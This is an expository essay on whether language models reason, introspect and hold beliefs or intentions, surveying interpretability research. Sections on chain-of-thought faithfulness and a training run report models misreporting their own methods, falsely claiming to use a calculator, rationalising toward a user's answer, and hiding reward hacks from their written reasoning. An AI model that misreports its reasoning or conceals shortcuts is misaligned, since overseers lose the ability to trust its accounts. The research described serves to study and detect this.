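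The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but an attribution graph for the sum in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way. This is a clear example of the gaming problem, since the training text must contain the school method many thousands of times and rarely describes the inside of a neural network.

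The model gave a false account of its method, but that is no reason to think it had merely stored the answer, and other evidence suggests that it hadn't. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums, where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would be no help. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

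### Exact algorithms and narrow rules

Some small networks do learn a well-defined algorithm, though not the one taught in schools. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network adds numbers by combining rotations. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

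The network performs these rotations with trigonometry. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

together with the matching one for the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which equals 1 when c is correct. If k is 1, the neighboring answers score about 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them. The researchers found these sines and cosines in the network's weights and activations. Removing the ones it relied on ruined its answers, while removing the rest did no harm.

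Larger models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied language models such as Llama 3 8B and found a small set of neurons that each follow a narrow rule. One neuron might favor certain answers when the first number falls in a particular range, and another might favor answers with a particular last digit. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they usually give the correct one the most support. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a given problem hurt performance more than disabling the same number of other neurons. These rules already accounted for most of a model's accuracy early in training, so they were not added late to a more general method.

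Claude's collection of tricks can add up to an exact method, just as the small network's calculation does. Combining its estimate with its rule about last digits always gives the right sum as long as the estimate is off by less than five. The two kinds of method differ more in how they handle unfamiliar cases. The trigonometric method works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers the small network can receive, while a collection of rules fitted to common numbers may fail on longer or stranger ones. Someone who thinks reasoning requires rules that work regardless of content will prefer the small network's method. Yet few people would say that the small network thinks, any more than a pocket calculator does, so using an exact algorithm can't be enough for thinking.

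### Does written reasoning include what influenced the answer?

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer a hard question. The chain can help the model reach its answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it later without computing it again. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

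Lindsey and colleagues compared a faithful chain of thought with two unfaithful ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. In one of the unfaithful chains, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. This was false, because it had no calculator. The graph also showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, though the graph could have missed a computation.

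In the third chain, the model worked backward from the user's answer. It had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Internally, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) Suppressing the features for the user's 4 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model produced a chain that ended at the new one. When they changed the suggested answer in the square root problem, the model still found the correct answer.

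That last comparison required no access to the model's activations, and researchers have used the same idea to measure faithfulness on a larger scale. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found faithfulness rates as low as 25 percent in reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

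Reasoning models typically write a private chain of thought followed by an answer for the user, and they may mention a hint in the chain but not in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5 percent of the private chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. A user who read only the answers would often not have known that the hint played a part.

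Results also depend on what counts as a mention. A model might note the hint and then solve the problem on its own, or it might give the hint as its reason for the answer, and a keyword search treats both alike. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a stricter rule, under which a chain passes only if it shows that the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model relied on it. Percentages from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare. They also come from cases where researchers planted an influence and knew what to look for, so nobody knows how often chains leave out influences that weren't planted.

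A chain of thought can also be unfaithful because the model has already settled on an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study of "reasoning theater", in which probes on the activations indicated that models settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning. But a probe that predicts the answer early may be detecting only a leaning that later steps could have reversed. To show that the later steps did not affect the answer, researchers would need to alter them and find that the answer stayed the same.

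### When training hides a shortcut

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are solutions that score well without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

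By the end of the run, words associated with hacking were 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions had increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

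Suppose that a model never mentions hacking when it solves a task properly. At the start of the run, reasoning that did not mention a hack would have raised the odds of a proper solution by a factor of

1 / 0.112 ≈ 8.9.

By the end, the factor was only

1 / 0.364 ≈ 2.7.

The same innocent-looking chain had become much weaker evidence of how the model reached its solution. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding these penalties removes one thing that can make a chain less reliable as evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the chain is faithful.

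### Asking a model about its own activations

Claude's account of its addition was wrong, but it might still be able to report other internal states correctly. In conversation, it is very hard to tell an accurate report from a plausible invention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

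Lindsey found the activation pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for prompts about other words. In a second prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a word's pattern to the model's activations while it processed this prompt and wrote its reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported noticing a thought before it named the concept, and named the right one.

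Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect a thought. Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make the model say "yes" more often. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

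Lindsey proposed four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state should be accurate, and it should depend causally on that state. The influence should run through the model's activations, so that the model isn't just inferring its state from its own earlier words. Finally, the model should represent that it is in that state. A model could output "love" because someone stimulated its features for love, without having noticed anything. The successful trials are good evidence for the first three criteria. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. He argues that to answer "yes" to a question about unusual thoughts, the model must in some way have registered that one was present.

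In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But when they had also injected the concept of bread into its activations earlier in the conversation, it accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgment must have depended partly on its earlier activations. When it accepted the word, it was wrong about where the word came from, much as Claude was wrong about how it added numbers.

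### What does the model detect?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of the injections, and Llama detected 31.7 percent at its best layer. Neither model reported an injected thought in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the experiment could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of several percent.

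The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen was right in at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Making it look as though the model had just said the injected word improved naming more than detection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The models sometimes name the concept correctly because the injection makes them more likely to say that word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations of their own behavior.

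Other controls gave less favorable results. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed clearly, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3 percent of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought of its own more often than it gave any of these other answers, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer, though it probably explains some of it.

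*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the process inside a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each of which responds to changes in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. When researchers returned the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they gave the gates their suppressed values without an injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time.

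The gates seem to form during training on preferred and rejected responses. Before this stage, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Training also seems to discourage models from reporting internal states. Removing the activation direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing.

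In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models detect interference with their activations specifically or just notice anything odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often classified these trials as injections too. The models still could not reliably tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied, and they conclude only that success on the original test does not show that models can introspect.

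Singh and colleagues also examined an earlier kind of experiment, in which researchers sorted a model's activations into two classes and asked the model to predict the class for new sentences. A simple classifier given only the words of the sentences did at least as well, so the model could have succeeded by reading the sentences, without special access to its own activations.

Singh and colleagues would not consider even special access enough. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on its internal state, but it would not represent anything about that state. The circuit in Gemma is more complicated, since it combines evidence from very many features. Still, a default "no" that switches off when the activations look unusual closely resembles the imaginary program. The circuit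 confirms that the model's reports depend on its activations, but not that the model represents those activations as its own thoughts.

### The philosophical case against calling it introspection

Some philosophers define introspection broadly, as a process in which a system represents its own mental states and can use those representations to control its behavior. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova calls this the lightweight account and argues that it leaves out what matters. She gives three arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

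Her first argument is that introspection requires a subject who persists while it takes place, and a language model has none. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, and different steps may run on computers in different data centers. The model may produce the words of an introspecting character without any introspection taking place, as a novelist does when writing a character's diary. One can reply that detecting an injected thought takes very little time, so it may not need a subject who lasts long. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" also suggests that earlier activations affect later judgments, though this link is far weaker than the continuity of a person's mental life.

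The second argument concerns a mistake that introspection is supposed to rule out, which is being wrong about whose state you have noticed. You can't notice a pain and be wrong about whose it is, the way you can be wrong about whose shoelace is untied when you look in a crowded mirror. Zakharova argues that a model's reports about itself rest on public, textual information that could equally support a judgment about another system. This is a strong objection to tests that a model could pass by reading its own output, but it applies less obviously to injected concepts, which don't appear in the text. Still, Qwen's answers about another model look very like the mistake she describes, because an injection into Qwen often led it to say that the thought was in someone else. Her objection is weaker at the layers where Qwen mostly reported the thought as its own.

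Her third argument is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. A laptop that slows down when it measures a high internal temperature uses information about its internal state to control its behavior, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. A defender of the lightweight account can answer that temperature isn't a mental state. But to apply that answer to a language model, the defender first has to show that the activations the model reports on are mental states, such as beliefs or intentions. The model's ability to detect an injected pattern does not show that.

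## Can an internal state be identified as a belief or an intention?

To find out whether some of a model's activations are beliefs or intentions, researchers often list what such a state does, then look for an internal state in the model that does the same things. A belief, for example, tracks how things are and helps determine what the believer does about them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile and would start from behavior instead. The most detailed attempt so far to find such an internal state is the search for a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones.

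### Four conditions for a belief

People's choices reveal what they believe. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains tomorrow than a dollar if it snows thinks that rain is more likely. There is even a way to pay people that rewards honesty about how confident they are. Suppose someone announces a probability x that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she privately thinks the probability is p, she can expect to receive

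p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

The last term is zero when x = p and otherwise reduces the payment, so she does best by announcing what she really thinks.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can inspect and change a model's activations far more precisely than a person's neurons. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They consider such a state belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

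- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state should usually be right on questions where they expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" comes out true, "Paris is not in France" should come out false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. The method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or".
- Uniformity: the same state, read in the same way, should indicate truth for cities, numbers and other subjects.
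- Use: the model should use the state in the way that one uses a belief.

The accuracy requirement allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language. To work out what the speakers mean, she has to assume that they are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Similarly, a method that works on settled facts could later reveal a model's mistakes.

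Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that marked truth differently for every subject might still keep track of what is true, but researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief do not require uniformity.

Use is the hardest condition to test. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the original state as a belief. But a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest person does, so a belief need not lead to any particular output. To predict the output, researchers would also need to know what the model is trying to do.

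### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes were highly accurate. However, Herrmann and Levinstein note that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had met the accuracy condition on the original sentences, but not the coherence condition.

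Collin Burns and colleagues had relied on coherence instead. Their method looks for a direction that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1:

P(s) + P(not s) = 1.

This method doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be even or odd, though nobody knows which. But truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. If most people in the West believe a sentence, they presumably don't believe its negation, so a direction for "most Westerners believe this" would satisfy the equation fairly well. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too.

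Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences and more varied tests. The sentences were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, and included negated and combined versions. The researchers first swapped activations in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. While the model judged the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", they replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Swaps at the city's name affected the answer, as expected, but so did swaps at the end of the sentence, where the model could have combined the information in it. The researchers therefore looked for a representation of truth there.

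Researchers found a direction in a model's activations by subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. Shifting activations along this direction made the model treat false statements as true, and shifting them the opposite way made it treat true statements as false. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it answers, and directions found this way affected its answers more than those found by other common methods. But the model's task was only to say whether statements were true or false, and people use their beliefs for much more than that.

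Marks and Tegmark also saw why negation had caused trouble. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary sentences about cities and their negated versions separated in opposite directions. Further on, the two directions were perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures by describing truth with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

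h ≈ m + t g + (t × n) q,

where m is an average activation, g is a general truth direction, and q is a second direction whose relation to truth flips when the sentence is negated. True and false ordinary sentences differ along g + q, while true and false negated sentences differ along g − q. Whether a probe trained on ordinary sentences also works on negated ones depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

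If q is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe gets negated sentences backward. If they are equally long, the two directions are perpendicular and the probe does no better than chance. If g is longer, the probe works. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements as they moved through the layers. Training a probe on both kinds of sentence helps because the effects of q cancel out, leaving g. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent in detecting more complicated lies.

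What q represents is less clear. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions track close association rather than truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it isn't, so association indicates truth in ordinary sentences and falsehood in negated ones.

Later work supports much of this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at each layer. From layer 4 on, the probes classified such facts almost perfectly, but from layers 4 to 10 they got almost all negated sentences wrong. Probes in the middle layers worked on both. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that truth probes are most accurate in the middle layers. High accuracy at one layer on one type of sentence is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

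*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether probes could have succeeded from the wording alone. It trained simple classifiers on the words of Marks and Tegmark's sentences, with no access to activations. These classifiers scored close to chance on most of the sets. When trained on ordinary and negated sentences about cities, they got 50 percent of negated sentences about Spanish words right. Probes trained on the same sentences had got 96 percent right in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one.

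The probes did worse on statements about numbers. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier was wrong every time, presumably because it had learned that sentences starting with a large number tend to be true. The probe on the smaller model was right only 7 percent of the time, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe on the larger model was right 55 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing. So far, truth directions have been uniform across some subjects but not all.

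Truth directions may depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single direction with a full linear probe in small language models. The single direction performed worse, and the gap grew with the share of facts that the model could not produce. This makes some sense if the direction reflects belief, since a model that doesn't know a fact may have no belief about it. But it also means that researchers cannot simply apply the direction to a subject the model doesn't know and treat the result as the model's opinion.

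### True, likely or widely believed?

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting something else that true sentences have in common. For a system trained to predict text, the most obvious candidate is how likely someone is to write the sentence. Marks and Tegmark could test this with negated sentences, which are often more likely when they are false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for ordinary sentences about cities, −0.63 for negated ones, and −0.89 for negated sentences about Spanish words. A probe that detected only likelihood would do very badly on the negated sentences, so the probes that do well on both kinds must be detecting something other than likelihood.

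It is harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or wide acceptance. Researchers could test it on popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A probe for what most people believe would label that claim true. But this test does not help with a property such as "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online", because researchers rely on experts and reference works to decide which sentences are true. If the experts were wrong about a sentence, its label in the answer key would be wrong too.

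There is some evidence that models handle reality and people's beliefs separately. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments. The system tested models with a prompt saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Models sometimes give James's answer when asked about reality, or the real answer when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy about people's beliefs from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy about reality stayed at 71 percent. Switching off a few other heads reduced accuracy about reality from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy about people's beliefs to 100 percent.

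Those results suggest that the model answers the two kinds of question with partly different components. They do not show that it distinguishes truth from common opinion, because the model learned about James from the prompt but would have learned common opinion from its training text. Wang and colleagues also define belief broadly, as a model's internal representation or expressed acceptance of a proposition as true, so their "belief heads" need not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

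Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern, from its content, what the pattern represents. The truth direction is a vehicle, and its content could be that a sentence is true, that experts accept it, or that reference works confirm it. If testing the direction on sentences with known answers can't show which of these it represents, it may help to look at how the model uses the direction. Suppose the model relies on it when giving advice, checking its own work and planning. Then even if the direction originally tracked expert opinion, the model treats that opinion as fact, much like a person who believes what she reads in an encyclopedia. But if the direction affects only the model's answers to true-or-false questions, it could be a record of what people call true.

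### Tacit knowledge

A truth direction shows how a model classifies a sentence it is reading. People also believe things they aren't thinking about. A geography teacher still believes that Paris is in France while deciding what to have for lunch. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, draws on work by the philosopher Martin Davies to offer an account of what it might be for a model to have this sort of standing knowledge.

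Davies described tacit knowledge of a rule as a middle case between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and looks it up. It merely conforms if its outputs match the rule's, however it produces them. It has tacit knowledge if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behavior, but it doesn't store the rule as a statement.

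Davies's most demanding condition is causal systematicity, which requires outputs that follow a common pattern to have a common cause inside the system. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", recommends a flight to Paris to someone who wants to see the tower, and mentions the Seine when describing the view. If one internal state causes all three outputs, changing it should change them together. Block's lookup machine would give the same replies but fail this condition.

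Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions if they were at all complex. Budding argues that transformers can, and cites as preliminary evidence an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to related prompts. For instance, the model generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

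The edit may have worked through a dormant pathway, so it doesn't show that the edited site held the tower's location beforehand. But the model's mention of the Brandenburg Gate is still informative, because no one inserted it. It shows that a single change to the tower's location can appropriately affect many outputs, as one would expect if the model treats the location as one piece of information. To identify the common cause of the original answers that depend on the location, researchers would need to find a state whose removal disrupts those answers but not others.

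The requirements for tacit knowledge are weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements in one respect, because a model could have tacit knowledge about the Eiffel Tower without any general way of marking sentences as true. Someone who thinks of beliefs as information that guides behavior may find tacit knowledge sufficient, while someone who thinks that believing something involves taking it to be true may also require such a marking.

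### Reading out a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. He challenges them to build a "thought logging" program that records a system's attitudes as they change. If a model read the story about Maxi, the log might record a belief, with a confidence of 0.9, that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, and a belief that Maxi thinks it is in the blue one.

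Most features that researchers have found represent concepts, and a list of concepts doesn't specify a proposition. Features for Maxi, chocolate, blue and green could all be active whether Maxi is right or wrong about where the chocolate is. A thought logger would also have to identify the model's attitude toward the proposition. A model that represents the chocolate as being in the green cupboard might believe it is there, suppose so for the sake of argument, or be writing a character who hopes so. Truth directions might help identify the attitude, but they don't show how the model combines concepts into a proposition.

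Researchers could also attribute too many beliefs to a model. A model that believes the chocolate is in the green cupboard presumably also believes that it is not in the blue cupboard, the oven or another country. Most people would accept all of these propositions if asked, but would not include them in a log of what they were thinking. Counting only the propositions that the model has represented and is using would keep the log shorter, but researchers would then need to show that the model is using each one.

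### Representations without clear dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. Almost every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two, so they don't conclude that models have beliefs and desires.

Suppose a chatbot's network represents a bridge as closed. If the chatbot routes a cyclist around the bridge, warns someone who plans to meet a friend there, and allows extra time for the journey, the representation functions as a belief would. If the chatbot mentions the closure only when someone asks whether the bridge is open, and otherwise sends people across it, the case for calling the representation a belief is much weaker, however accurately a probe can read the closure from the network's activations.

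Goldstein and Levinstein's main worry is again that models' answers are unstable. They find it suggestive but not decisive that models' behavior in games resembles the elaborate planning that beliefs and desires make possible. They also note that questions about representation are primarily about the underlying network, while questions about action are about the chatbot that developers build on it. A finding about the network may therefore not apply to every chatbot that uses it.

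The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions shows that they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein instead start from existing theories and check what each one requires. They also mention that models may be so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite fact about whether words such as "belief" apply to them.

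### Do models have intentions?

Beliefs and intentions can have the same content but play different roles. If the fridge turns out to be empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, while someone who intends there to be beer in it should go shopping. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams examines whether models contain anything like intentions, and the abstract on PhilPeople describes the result as mixed.

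In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, Williams lists five typical features of intentions: they direct behavior, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, involve commitment, and play a part in planning. He tests two candidates against this list, the task vector (also called a function vector) and the planned rhyme that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude.

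A task vector comes from a prompt that gives examples of a task. If a prompt lists "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small" and then gives "up", a model will continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues extracted a pattern of activation that plays an important part in producing such answers. When they added it to the activations of a model that was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Other vectors produce Spanish translations or capital cities. Such a vector is fairly abstract, because it specifies what to do with a word rather than which word to produce. It also depends partly on the researchers' choices. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) changed how they selected the attention heads used to build the vector, which made it substantially more accurate.

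Both candidates seem to direct behavior, since activating them makes the model do something. But Williams points out that whether they do depends on what "directing" means. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because that is why hearts evolved. In pretraining, a model predicts text that people wrote and produces none of its own, so a task vector's power to drive the model's output could be a side effect of its usefulness for prediction. Later training rewards responses the model itself wrote, so it could give the same vector the function of producing them. On this view, whether a state is an intention depends partly on how the model came to have it, which examining its present activations could not reveal.

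The evidence of planning is stronger for rhymes than for task vectors, since the experiments on task vectors didn't look for it. A person who intends to go abroad next summer will also form an intention to buy tickets. In Claude, the planned word "rabbit" similarly influenced the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn this into a general test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the preceding text to fit it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, a feature for "accountant" could make a model write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with size. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

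Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call it universal in models with at least a billion parameters. They studied 23 open models and found that adding a vector at the end of one line of verse changed both the rhyme of the next line and the words leading up to it. They also looked for planning in answers to questions, where a planned answer such as "elephant" should lead the model to write "an" first. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. But when they swapped activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

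These findings may be compatible. Adding a vector shows that a model can use a planned rhyme if someone supplies one, while swapping the model's own activations is a better test of whether it normally uses one. If that explains the difference, many models can plan but rarely do so when they write verse.

Williams thinks both candidates resemble intentions least in their lack of commitment. People can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but an intention commits them to one course of action. Someone who intends to have lunch with a friend today doesn't, if she is rational, also intend to be on a plane at that time. In Claude, by contrast, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the end of a poem's first line, and both influenced what came next. In this respect, they are more like competing desires. The program also picks each word at random according to the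 model's probabilities, so the same poem could end in "rabbit" on one run and "habit" on another. Williams thinks that biasing the output in this way may be good enough for the tasks models perform, though he accepts that researchers may still find another state that settles on one option.

The random choice is a fairly weak objection by itself. A person might also decide differently if we rewound her life by a minute, and that wouldn't show that she had failed to decide. The parallel activity is a stronger objection, but a person who is still choosing also has several options in mind. The better question is whether the model settles on one option before it reaches the end of the line.

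Commitment also involves sticking to a decision unless there is a reason to reconsider it. The evidence suggests that much of a model's steadiness comes from the text it has already written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model predicted their upcoming tokens. Prediction was much worse for tokens further ahead. But as the models' output accumulated, the R² of these predictions rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen, and the models kept more closely to their plans. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that task vectors also form when the model needs them, at particular tokens, instead of persisting throughout a prompt.

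A defender of intentions in models could say that a model makes up its mind by writing, just as some people commit themselves to a plan by putting it in a diary. The comparison is limited because the diary's owner already intends to keep the appointment. A model that has written "His hunger was like a starving" may continue with "rabbit" because it decided on the word earlier, or because few other words would now fit. Researchers could test which explanation is right by removing the planned word from the model's activations after it has written most of the line, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the model still ends the line in the same way.

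## Can a discovery about the mechanism show that a system does not think?

Researchers who search a model for beliefs assume that a neural network could contain them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that one kind of network could not. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does. A language model is a neural network, so the argument may apply to it more directly than to people.

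### The argument from neural networks

Eliminativism about something is the claim that it does not exist. Nearly everyone is now an eliminativist about witches. The argument for eliminativism about beliefs goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyday psychology treats each belief as a separate state with its own content, which can cause one action or inference and play no part in another.
2. A network that stores all its information in the same weights has no such states.
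3. If the best theory of the mind contains nothing that beliefs could plausibly be, there are no beliefs.
4. Therefore, if minds are such networks, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues support premise 1 with ordinary examples. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Clouseau might have relied on either belief or both, and we normally assume that one of these possibilities is what actually happened.

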